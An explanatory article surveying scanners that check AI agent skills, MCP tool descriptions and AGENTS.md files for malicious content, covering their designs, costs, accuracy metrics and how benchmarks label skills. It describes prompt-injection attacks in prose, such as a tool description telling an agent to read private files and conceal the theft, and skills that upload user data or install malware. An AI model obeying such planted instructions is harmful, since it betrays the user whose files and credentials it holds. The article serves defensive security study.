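# How Accurate Are Automated Scanners of AI Agent Skills, Prompts and Tool Descriptions?

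## Agent extensions written in ordinary language, and what it means to scan them accurately

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, run commands, call online services and work through a task over many steps. People extend agents the way they extend web browsers, by installing small packages that strangers have published. Unlike a browser add-on, such a package may contain no program code. Much of it is ordinary prose that the agent reads and acts on.

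Public marketplaces now hold far more of these packages than people could check by hand. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP, one of the larger catalogues, lists more than four million skill files. Several marketplaces therefore run scanners, which are programs that use fixed rules or another language model to read an extension and report whether it looks risky or malicious. A user who sees a clean report and an honest author whose work has been blocked both want to know how far to trust the result. That depends on what these extensions are, what counts as malicious, and which of the scanner's errors a given percentage measures.

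### Skills, tool descriptions and prompt files

An agent skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and often scripts and reference documents. The AI company Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how an agent loads one. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the text that the model reads before anything the user types. When a task seems to call for a skill, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md. It opens any other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents, which includes a Python script that extracts form fields and a separate file of form-filling instructions that the agent needs to open only if it has a form to fill in.

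Once the agent has read SKILL.md, it follows the instructions with whatever powers it already has. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an installed skill as part of the agent's "effective program". According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), installing a skill typically gives it the full rights of the local user, with little scrutiny or confirmation. The agent can then read or send any file that the user can, and so, in effect, can whoever wrote the skill.

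Tool descriptions reach the model by another route, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Under the MCP specification, each tool a server offers has a name, an optional description in plain words and a schema of the inputs it expects. The model reads this text to decide when and how to call the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that a description can also carry malicious instructions. The company built a tool for adding two numbers, with a description that told the model to read the user's private files and pass their contents along. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. Its confirmation window did not show the full input to the tool, so the user could not see the stolen data. A server can also change a description after the user has approved it.

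Prompt and configuration files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, contain a software team's rules for coding agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, prescribes no fields, so the team can write plain text under any headings it likes. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how the agent finds the file at the start of a session, adds its content to the prompt and keeps it there until the session ends.

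All of these texts influence an agent because language models follow instructions in the content they read, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on their blog. The maintainers added that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. An attacker can influence an agent more easily through a skill than through an email, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions.

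Text in an extension can influence an agent without controlling it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested malicious project files meant to make coding agents produce insecure software, with two files for each of 12 classes of weakness. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, attempted 36 programming tasks with and without the files. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or files. The test was small and measured insecure code rather than theft, so it does not show that hostile text is harmless. But a scanner that reads an extension without running it can judge only the instructions in the text, not whether a given agent would follow them.

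### Harm in the prose

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a skill that summarises CSV files, the plain-text tables that spreadsheets export. A benign version needs only a few lines telling the agent to open the file, work out what the columns hold and write a summary. The malicious version adds a final step that tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, under the pretext of validation. The skill's folder needs no script for this, because the agent can already upload files.

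The upload is not suspicious in itself either, since many legitimate skills send a user's data to an online service because that is what the user installed them for. To tell a malicious upload from a legitimate one, a reader has to know whose address it is and whether a person who asked for a summary would expect the file to leave the machine. Conventional antivirus software does not make these judgments. OpenClaw, the project behind a popular open-source agent and its skill marketplace, ClawHub, acknowledged when it introduced malware scanning that a skill that uses natural language to direct an agent towards something malicious will not trigger a virus signature.

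Real cases mostly follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. The most common type, however, was an instruction to download and run code from somewhere else. The prose in such a skill delivers an ordinary malicious program, so a scanner may have something concrete to find, such as a link or a command, whereas the CSV summariser gives it much less to detect.

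### Malicious, vulnerable and dual-use

A malicious extension is built to harm its user. A vulnerable extension causes harm that its author did not intend. For example, an honest author might write a skill that obeys any comment on a proposed code change, which lets any outsider who can post a comment steer the agent. A dual-use extension can serve good or bad ends depending on who runs it and where. Examples include tools for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and password managers, which must handle the secrets a thief would want.

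Scanners and studies often group malicious skills with those that are risky because of developers' mistakes, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, without separating bad intent from mistakes. A scanner from the networking company Cisco rated 10.7% "critical". Liu and colleagues themselves confirmed only 0.16% as malicious. These figures need not contradict one another, since each counts something different. But reporting 26.1% as the share of malicious skills would overstate it by a factor of more than a hundred. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Liu and colleagues call their 632 harmful elements "vulnerabilities" even though they say attackers put them there deliberately.

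Yang and colleagues use a finer scheme that sorts skills by intent and harm. Skills with malicious intent count as "malicious" whether or not they would succeed in causing harm. Skills with legitimate intent are "risky" if they could do damage and "benign" if not. A skill is "suspicious" if nobody can reliably establish its intent, as with unexplained hidden instructions. They left risky and suspicious skills out of their tests because the scanners do not explicitly distinguish those categories. This is a fair way to run a test, but it removes many of the cases on which a human reviewer would also hesitate.

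### Why marketplaces began to scan

ClawHavoc, a campaign that came to light on ClawHub in February 2026, made scanning a public concern. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi, working with an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallets and video summarisers, and their documentation included an instruction to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, some disguised as security scanners. The same month OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines, would check every skill on ClawHub, with a language model also analysing the whole package. Skills that the model classifies as benign are approved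 automatically, and those it classifies as malicious are blocked from download.

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords and keys. Of these candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the remaining 605 were legitimate dual-use tools with security-related functions.

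Liu and colleagues call their 0.16% a lower bound. When they re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were missed attacks, which would mean roughly 80 more across the whole group. They also never ran the roughly 94,000 skills that matched no pattern. There is also an error in the other direction. The catalogues removed all 157 skills on request, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation, but when Yang and colleagues re-read the same skills, they judged only 95 to be malicious and 34 to be benign. Counting only those 95 lowers the share to about 0.10%.

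Disagreements over labels are far too small to explain the gap between 12% on ClawHub and a fraction of one per cent elsewhere. A few prolific attackers explain much of it. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, and one campaign for nearly all of those in Koi's first count. The base rate, meaning the share of a marketplace's items that are malicious, can therefore jump within weeks when a single group starts uploading.

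### What "accurate" means for a scanner

In a hypothetical example, three scanners each check the same 100 skills, of which 10 are malicious and 90 are benign. One scanner is selective, one flags everything and one flags nothing.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 10) | Benign skills flagged (of 90) | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 47% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
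| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0.50 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags, which is 8 of 10 for the selective scanner. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign items it flags, here 9 of 90. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 8 of 17, or 47%. A user looking at a warning cares about precision, which falls as malicious skills become rarer, even if the scanner does not change.

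A scanner that flags every skill has perfect recall, because it misses no malicious ones. But it is useless, because the user learns nothing from a result that is the same for every skill. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, misleads in the opposite direction. The selective scanner gets 89 of the 100 skills right (8 malicious and 81 benign), while the scanner that flags nothing gets 90 right even though it misses all 10 malicious skills.

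F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A scanner that does well on one and badly on the other gets a low F1, which is why flagging everything scores only 0.18 in the table. But flagging everything scores higher when a larger share of the test set is malicious. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. A scanner that flagged all of them would score 0.75, while the best purely rule-based scanner they tested scored 0.771.

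For scanners that give each item a score, AUROC is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented skills form 900 pairs of one malicious and one benign item. If the selective scanner's only scores are "flag" and "pass", it ranks 648 pairs correctly and ties on 234, so its AUROC is (648 + 234/2) / 900 = 0.85. The other two scanners tie on every pair and get 0.5. AUROC does not depend on a marketplace's blocking threshold, and it does not show how many benign skills a particular threshold would block.

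Real scanners can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. In Yang and colleagues' test, ClawHub's own rule-based moderation engine had perfect precision because it blocked none of the 591 benign skills, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones, a recall of 7.4%. Outside a test set, recall often can't be known. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000 from seven marketplaces. Two researchers checked every flagged skill by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%. Calculating recall would also require knowing how many of the roughly 149,000 unflagged skills were malicious.

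All these measures also depend on who decided which items were malicious. Suppose 5 of the selective scanner's 9 false alarms were vulnerable skills, with real security holes that their authors had left by accident. A study would report a precision of 47% if it counted only malicious skills as correct flags, but 76% (13 of the same 17 warnings) if it counted any genuine danger.

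## How scanners turn an extension into a verdict

Most scanners first go through a skill's files and record findings, which are notes that a particular passage looks dangerous, usually with a severity from low to critical. They then apply a block rule to the findings to decide whether to block the skill. Two scanners with different block rules can therefore record the same findings and still reach different decisions.

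Yang and colleagues listed the scanners that marketplaces use. ClawHub runs NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and its own rule-based engine. skillmd.com runs SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner and a simple checker of its own. skills.sh uses commercial services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket, which run on those companies' servers, so outsiders cannot examine how they work. SkillsMP and skills.rest run no scanner. Yang and colleagues studied the four marketplace scanners whose public code gave them a clear basis for a block. They added two community-made scanners, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, because independent benchmarks had ranked these above the marketplaces' scanners.

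### Fixed rules

A static rule is often a text pattern, such as one that matches any command to download a script and run it immediately. The scanner searches the skill's files for these patterns and reports each match as a finding. This process doesn't use a language model, so the same skill gets the same result unless somebody changes the rules.

ClawHub's engine has no public name, and Yang and colleagues call it ClawHub-Mod. Its rules detect signs of credential theft, prompt injection (text meant to hijack an agent's instructions) and other suspicious behaviour. Each match has a severity, and the engine converts the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Yang and colleagues count only "malicious" as a block. ClawHub offers the engine only as an online service, so the researchers rebuilt it from the public source code and ran their copy on six skills with published ClawHub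 results. The copy reproduced all six decisions and the findings behind them. This was a small test, but the copy also uses the original rule files unchanged.

Kurt Payne's skillscan-security adds chain rules, which match when a skill does two things that are more worrying together than apart, such as reading a secret and contacting the network. Each finding has a severity and a confidence score, and the strict policy ignores findings with low confidence. The scanner blocks a skill if any remaining finding matches a rule that is enough by itself to block it, or if the combined score reaches 70. A chain can push the score far above 70. In the documentation for an earlier version of SkillScan, the project behind the scanner, a demonstration skill that steals secrets scores 285, with one finding for opening a credentials file and another for the chain.

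SkillScan's documentation recommends running the scanner as a free first pass and paying for a language model only if the rules do not block the skill. This saves money, but the language model can't correct the rules' false alarms because it is never run on the skills they block. Such false alarms are easy to imagine, since any legitimate skill that logs in to an online service with a secret key also reads a secret and contacts the network.

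### Rules with a language model added

Cisco's skill-scanner also begins with rules. Its *Skill Scanner* documentation describes pattern matching over all files, along with data-flow analysis of shell commands and Python code. Data-flow analysis follows a value through a program, for example from the line that reads a password to the line that sends it over the network. Tracing that path is better evidence of a leak than finding a password read and a network call in the same file, because the script might be sending something else.

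Users can then switch on an LLM. The scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, with instructions to report security problems and give each a threat category, severity and explanation. It merges the LLM's findings with those from the rules, keeping the higher severity where they overlap. Yang and colleagues count a skill as blocked if any finding is high or critical, which matches Cisco's definition of an unsafe result.

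Because skill-scanner merges findings this way, switching on the LLM can help it catch more malicious skills, but the LLM can only add findings or make them more severe, not remove them. Suppose a rule wrongly flags an example in a skill's documentation as a dangerous command and rates it high severity. Even if the LLM reads the surrounding text correctly and reports nothing, the rule's finding stays and the scanner still blocks the skill.

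Cisco has optional features that change this. Cisco's *FAQ* describes a "meta-analyzer", a second LLM pass that reviews all the findings and filters out likely false alarms. A consensus mode runs the LLM several times and keeps only the findings that a majority of runs agree on. Yang and colleagues list neither feature in their test settings, so their results may not hold for a user who turns them on.

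The project page for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, including prompt injection, data theft and software libraries with known security holes. Eight of the patterns concern the permissions and descriptions of MCP tools. With the LLM switched on, three more analysers inspect each file for problems such as a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. A further LLM pass then checks every finding, whether from the rules or the other analysers, against the file it came from and discards any that it cannot confirm with enough confidence. This pass can clear a harmless skill that skill-scanner would have to block, but it can also clear a malicious one if the reviewing model makes a mistake.

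SkillSpector adds up points for the findings that remain. According to NVIDIA, a critical finding counts for 50 points, a high one for 25, a medium one for 10 and a low one for 5. The scanner then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score of up to 20 is labelled "SAFE" and one from 21 to 50 "CAUTION". For a score of 51 or more, the scanner recommends "DO NOT INSTALL", which Yang and colleagues treat as a block.

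The project page also cites research in which skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to contain a vulnerability. This may be the reason for the multiplier. But that research covered vulnerabilities of any kind, and the deliberate attacks that Liu and colleagues confirmed were mostly in SKILL.md, not in scripts.

### Agents as auditors

AI-Infra-Guard uses an LLM agent for the whole scan, and the agent can open and search files as it works. In the collection stage, the agent inspects the skill's files to learn what the project contains. In the audit stage, it compares what SKILL.md describes with what the skill actually does, and reports any malicious behaviour or exploitable weakness with evidence. In the review stage, it considers whether each problem is feasible, drops false alarms and merges duplicates.

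The agent's rules are plain-language criteria instead of patterns, an approach that Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call "Prompt-as-Rule" in *Securing the AI Agent*, Tencent's technical report on the system. They argue that fixed rules suit a known program with a known flaw, but that judging a skill requires an understanding of code and text that no pattern can express. One weakness of this approach is that an LLM that reads a hostile skill might obey it. The skill auditor builds on Tencent's auditor for MCP servers, which the team designed to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

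The scanner starts from a safety score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding that remains after the review, with larger penalties for more severe findings. The scanner does not turn the score into a verdict, so Yang and colleagues chose to count a score of 60 or less as a block, which takes one high or critical finding, or two medium ones. The scanner's error rates in their study depend partly on that cutoff.

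The last design, skill-vetter, is itself a skill. A user named spclaudehome published it on ClawHub, a marketplace whose skills it can audit. It is a written procedure in which a coding agent checks a skill's source, reads its files, assesses its permissions and classifies its risk. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, which they allowed to read and search files but not to browse the web or run code. The agent looked in every file for a list of warning signs, such as access to credentials or deliberately unreadable code, and judged whether the permissions the skill requested suited its stated purpose. It then wrote a report with a risk level and a verdict, and the researchers counted "do not install" as a block.

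No formula connects skill-vetter's findings to its verdict. The agent can list several red flags and still recommend installation if it finds an innocent explanation for them. This lets it use context, but makes it harder to tell why it blocked a skill. When Yang and colleagues studied its false alarms, they had to sample up to three red flags at random from each report because the reports didn't show which ones had determined the verdict. Their test also limited the source check, since the agent had no web access and the test collections held no information about the skills' sources or reputations. A user who runs skill-vetter on a live marketplace page could give it more of that information.

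### One harmless skill under three block rules

A hypothetical skill tracks parcels. Following the instructions in its SKILL.md, the agent runs a short script whenever the user asks where a parcel is. The script reads the user's API key, a kind of password for an online service, from an environment variable, a named setting stored on the computer. It sends the key and the tracking number to the parcel company's server. The company issued the key for this purpose, so the skill is benign.

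Real scanners have misjudged skills like this. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, for instance to confirm an appointment. In their test, a scanner blocked it for sending its API key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key.

Suppose skill-scanner, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard each report the same two findings about the parcel tracker, a high-severity one for reading the key and a medium-severity one for sending data to an outside address. NVIDIA gives these severities to the corresponding patterns in its list, though another scanner might rate them differently. Under skill-scanner's rule, the high finding alone is enough for a block. SkillSpector adds 25 points for the high finding and 10 for the medium one, then multiplies the total by 1.3 because the skill has a script, which gives 45.5 points and a "CAUTION" label. In AI-Infra-Guard,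 the high finding lowers the score to 60 or below, which also means a block.

The table adds two variations. In one, the scanners rate both findings as medium. In the other, they also report a critical finding, because SkillSpector has a separate rule for credentials that are read from an environment variable and sent over the network, and the parcel tracker's script sends its credential this way.

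| Findings on the parcel tracker | skill-scanner | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high, one medium | Blocks | 45.5 points, caution | Blocks |
| Two medium | Passes | 26 points, caution | Blocks |
| One critical, one high, one medium | Blocks | 110.5 points, over the top of the 100-point scale, blocks | Blocks |

Changing one severity rating reverses skill-scanner's decision, and adding one finding reverses SkillSpector's. In the last row, SkillSpector's result also depends on the reviewing model. If that model discards the critical finding because the key is going back to the company that issued it, the score returns to 45.5. If it discards all three findings, the score is zero. AI-Infra-Guard's review stage can clear the skill in the same way. With skill-scanner, at least in the configuration that Yang and colleagues tested, a high-severity finding from the rules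 is final.

SkillSpector's scores do not always follow its published arithmetic. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for a program that runs several scanners together, shows sample results for a demonstration skill. The skill is described as a tool for summarising a CSV file, but it also prints every environment variable on the computer. SkillSpector reported one high and one medium finding, which should come to 45.5 points for a skill that includes a script, but the sample score is 31. SkillSpector may give less weight to findings with lower confidence, or the formula may have changed between versions. Either score gives the label "CAUTION". In the same sample, skill-scanner reported no findings and labelled the skill safe.

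A company may also recommend a stricter rule than its scanner applies. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises developers to hold back any release with a critical or high finding until they fix the problem or formally accept the risk. A developer who followed this advice would hold back the parcel tracker, although its SkillSpector score warrants only caution.

On ClawHub, none of these rules decides the verdict alone. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, results from the fixed rules are only background for a final review, and AI-Infra-Guard cannot block a skill by itself. ClawScan does the final review, using the scanners' findings and the skill's instructions, files and declared permissions. In the July 2026 version, the reviewer was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents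 fit together as a user would expect. For example, a parcel tracker that openly asks for a parcel company's key should pass. When Yang and colleagues say that a scanner blocked a skill, they mean that the scanner's output met the condition they had set, and ClawHub might not have blocked the same skill.

### Trained classifiers

Developers can also train a classifier on skills labeled malicious or benign. A classifier produces a score but no findings. The simplest kind counts the words and two-word phrases in a skill and gives extra weight to those that are rare in other skills. Training assigns each word or phrase a positive or negative value, and the classifier flags a skill if the weighted total is above a cutoff. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier of this kind, with 120,000 words and phrases, as a baseline for its own more sophisticated classifier.

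Their classifier, also called SkillScreen, is a small language model that reads SKILL.md followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious." It outputs three numbers, which rate how likely the text is to contradict the sentence (C), support it (E) or do neither (N). The skill's score, between 0 and 1, is exp(E) / (exp(C) + exp(E) + exp(N)). For example, if C were 0, E were 2 and N were −1, the score would be about 0.84. Huang and colleagues then use a separate set of labelled skills to choose a threshold that catches 99% of the malicious ones, and send every skill that scores at or above it to a human reviewer.

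An operator can move this threshold by tiny amounts to trade missed attacks against false alarms, whereas a single extra finding can move SkillSpector's total by 25 or 50 points. But SkillScreen's score comes without reasons, so a reviewer who received the parcel tracker with a score of 0.84 would have to work out what was supposedly wrong with it. SkillScreen also checks only SKILL.md, so Huang and colleagues leave malicious behaviour that exists only in a skill's scripts to tools that examine the whole package.

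### Cost and time per scan

Fixed rules need little computing power and are mostly fast. When Yang and colleagues ran them on a 16-core desktop processor, ClawHub-Mod took an average of 0.05 seconds per skill, SkillSpector's rules 1 second and skill-scanner's rules 4 seconds. The slowest, skillscan-security, took 25 seconds.

The researchers tested the designs that use an LLM with three models: Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the range of the three models' averages. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The costs are based on the prices that the service OpenRouter charged for each model.

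| Scanner with an LLM | Thousands of tokens per skill | Seconds per skill | Dollars per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 8.2 to 11.3 | 21.6 to 69.3 | 0.0004 to 0.031 |
| SkillSpector | 49.3 to 73.2 | 20.5 to 160.0 | 0.003 to 0.162 |
| skill-vetter | 95.4 to 175.6 | 69.7 to 137.3 | 0.001 to 0.506 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 169.5 to 306.2 | 109.5 to 271.0 | 0.005 to 0.553 |

Skill-scanner uses the fewest tokens because it relies on a single prompt, while AI-Infra-Guard usually uses the most because it sends an agent through three stages. Cost depends even more on the model's price than on the number of tokens. AI-Infra-Guard used far fewer tokens with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6 but cost almost 120 times as much. The times are harder to compare because the researchers ran Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on their own four graphics processors and accessed GPT-5.4 over the internet. They also switched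 off Qwen3.6's step-by-step reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds.

A fraction of a cent or half a dollar per skill may not matter to someone installing one, but it matters to a marketplace. At these prices, scanning all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub once would cost about $34 with the cheapest combination, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, and about $47,000 with the most expensive, AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4. The marketplace would have to pay again whenever an author updated a skill. Trained classifiers avoid most of this expense. SkillScreen scores 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor. By comparison, Huang and colleagues paid between $0.80 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills for commercial models that judged each skill from a single prompt.

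Scans that used more tokens or took longer were not more accurate. Across the 12 combinations of scanner and model, Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.23 between tokens and F1, and −0.35 between time and F1. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The combinations that used more tokens or time therefore did slightly worse, if anything, but with only 12 combinations, correlations this weak could easily be chance. The comparison also mixes different designs and models, so it can't show what would happen if one scanner with one model used more tokens or time. Still, it gives a marketplace little reason to assume that a scanner is better because it reads more or takes longer.

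## How test skills are labelled malicious or benign

Wrong labels distort a scanner's score. If a test set lists a harmless skill as malicious, for example, a scanner that correctly passes it loses recall. Researchers get labels by writing malicious skills themselves, running skills in a sandbox (an isolated environment that records what a program does), having people read the skills, or reusing existing scanners' verdicts. Most large test sets combine several of these methods.

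### Attacks written for the test

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortifyBench, a test set generated by a program that puts exactly one known type of attack into each malicious skill. The program assigns the label when it generates the skill, which Bhardwaj says eliminates both labelling errors and disagreement between annotators. Annotators can't disagree because no person labels the skills, but a label can still be wrong if the program didn't write the skill it was supposed to write.

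Such errors seem to be rare. Yang and colleagues used 643 synthetic malicious skills from five test sets and kept the original labels. They later examined every skill that at least one scanner had missed, which covered nearly all of the 643 because ClawHub's rule engine caught only five. Six had no identifiable malicious payload. Four contained invisible characters that concealed nothing, and the other two had no malicious content in the files supplied.

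Constructed attacks are less varied than you would expect from their number. For example, 100 of the 643 skills came from inserting 36 malicious instructions into 20 ordinary skills. Yang and colleagues also note that constructed attacks differ more clearly from benign skills than real attacks do, which makes them easier to catch.

### Confirming behaviour in a sandbox

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attacks they constructed worked. Of their 3,944 malicious skills, 3,214 were generated, 703 were collected from ClawHub and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. They planned the generated skills to cover 108 combinations of where an attack sits, what it does and how it is inserted. Attacks in code combine nine behaviours with four insertion methods, attacks in the instructions combine 15 behaviours with three methods, and attacks split between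 the two combine nine behaviours with three methods (9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108).

For each combination, a language model wrote an attack into a copy of a real skill and listed signs that would show the attack had worked, such as contact with a particular web domain. The coding agent OpenCode then received an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, while the sandbox recorded file access, processes and network connections. A skill passed if the record contained at least one listed sign, or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged with at least 0.7 confidence that the expected behaviour had occurred. Failed skills went back for up to three rewrites, and 3,214 of 3,757 candidates eventually passed.

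This evidence is strong for attacks in code, which left a median of seven matching traces each, but weaker for the 1,300 attacks written purely as instructions, about 40% of the generated set. Those attacks leave no trace in the system record, so their labels depend mainly on how GPT-5.4-mini interpreted the agent's reply. A skill passed whether the agent obeyed the malicious instruction or noticed it and refused, but a refusal shows only that the agent objected to the text. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini to run two of the tested scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and AI-Infra-Guard. Those scanners may have had an advantage, because the same model had helped label the skills.

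*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that unless researchers list the signs of success in advance, they can look at a run afterwards and count it as an attack because it seems suspicious. But a fixed list does not help with attacks that never start. MalSkillBench gave each run six minutes with one agent and one request, so a discarded skill might have worked with a different agent or a later request.

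The same problem affects the best-known collection of real malicious skills. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives further details of the study that confirmed 157 of them. The researchers ran each candidate three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of the 413 unconfirmed candidates they later re-examined, 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated in that time. They did not count these as missed attacks, but the tests could not show what the triggers would do. If even a small share of the dormant skills were harmful, the true number of malicious skills could be well above 157.

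### Human reviewers

Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill as malicious only if both reviewers rated that judgement at least "probable". They report 94.5% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is unclear what the 94.5% refers to, because they also report nine disagreements, which would be 98.8% agreement across all 762 skills reviewed. Both percentages are high, but the same two reviewers had written the patterns that selected the candidates, so they already shared an idea of what a malicious skill looked like.

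Yang and colleagues reached different conclusions when they re-read these 157 skills and the MalSkillBench skills collected from a real marketplace. They first removed duplicates from the MalSkillBench set, which cut it from 703 skills to 193. They then sorted the skills by intent and harm into the four categories described earlier: malicious, suspicious (unclear intent), risky (legitimate intent but possible harm) and benign.

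| Collection, all labelled malicious at first | Skills re-read | Malicious | Benign | Risky or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 95 | 34 | 28 |
| MalSkillBench, wild part | 193 | 148 | 19 | 26 |

Yang and colleagues upheld the malicious label for 243 of the 350 skills they re-reviewed, or 69%. Their labels are not necessarily better, because they give no agreement rate for the re-review, and Liu and colleagues had watched the skills run. Part of the gap also arises because Yang and colleagues don't count a skill as malicious if it endangers its user but shows no sign of bad intent. Still, 94.5% agreement between two colleagues is little evidence that outsiders would agree with them.

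Few other figures for human agreement exist. Two researchers with at least four years' experience in security reviewed MalSkillBench's 703 wild skills and resolved disagreements by discussion, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed. The same reviewers agreed on every skill in a sample of 300 generated ones. That task was easier because they could see the sandbox evidence and only had to judge whether the existing label was right.

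Yang and colleagues left risky and suspicious skills out of their scanner tests, which removed 54 of the 350 wild skills (15%). The 53 benign skills that remained were not typical, because all of them had previously been labelled malicious. A scanner's false-positive rate on them measures how often it flags harmless skills that look dangerous, and the rate may be very different for ordinary calendar or weather skills.

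The other 538 benign skills in the test came from synthetic test sets and kept their original labels. Yang and colleagues did not apply the four categories to them. Some of these skills had real security holes, such as obeying instructions in comments on proposed code changes. The team counted warnings about these holes as false alarms, but a user might well have wanted those warnings.

### A third label

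Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) and a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, drew the 5,520 cases in SkillTrustBench from a pool of 62,652 marketplace skills. They labelled 1,643 cases normal, 1,014 suspicious and 2,863 malicious. SkillGuardBench, a set of 581 packages described in the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), also has benign, suspicious and malicious labels.

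Papers define these labels differently. SkillTrustBench uses "suspicious" for insecure skills with no established malicious purpose. Yang and colleagues would call those skills "risky", and they use "suspicious" for skills whose intent they cannot determine.

The *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* uses 556 cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. Because some scanners only block or pass a skill, it combines the suspicious and malicious cases for scoring. A scanner that flagged all 285 malicious skills and nothing else would have a recall of 73% (285 of 390). Its recall would be 100% under Yang and colleagues' approach, which leaves out suspicious cases.

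Tencent also makes AI-Infra-Guard, one of the products tested on SkillTrustBench, so it has a commercial interest in the results. However, Yang and colleagues report that the community-made skill-vetter had the highest recall and F1.

### Combining the collections

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources into a single test set. Eleven of the sources supplied 8,414 malicious skills with adequate evidence. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and also removing copies that differed only in formatting left 7,539.

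Many of these were variations on the same template, so the researchers also grouped them into 4,588 "structural families". After masking details such as names, web addresses and file paths, they scored pairs of skills for similarity, based mostly on shared three-word sequences and distinctive vocabulary, and linked any two that scored at least 0.68. A family contains every skill connected by these links, directly or indirectly, so some members may not be very similar to each other. The largest family has 146 skills. Being in the same family doesn't mean that two skills have the same author.

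In 34 cases, one source labelled a text malicious and another labelled the same text benign. Wang and colleagues removed these from the test set without deciding which source was right. The sources probably disagree more often, because a conflict can be detected only when two sources include the same text. For instance, Wang and colleagues accepted all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills as malicious, with "strong" labels. Three months later, Yang and colleagues judged 34 of those skills benign.

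Wang and colleagues recorded the kind of evidence behind each label separately from its strength. They credited 4,180 of the 8,414 malicious records with both human review and runtime evidence, but this overstates how much checking took place. The figure includes all 3,944 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Of these, Guo and colleagues' reviewers read the 703 found in the wild and a sample of 300 generated ones, while the sandbox tests were for generated skills, so only the 300 sampled skills clearly had both kinds of evidence.

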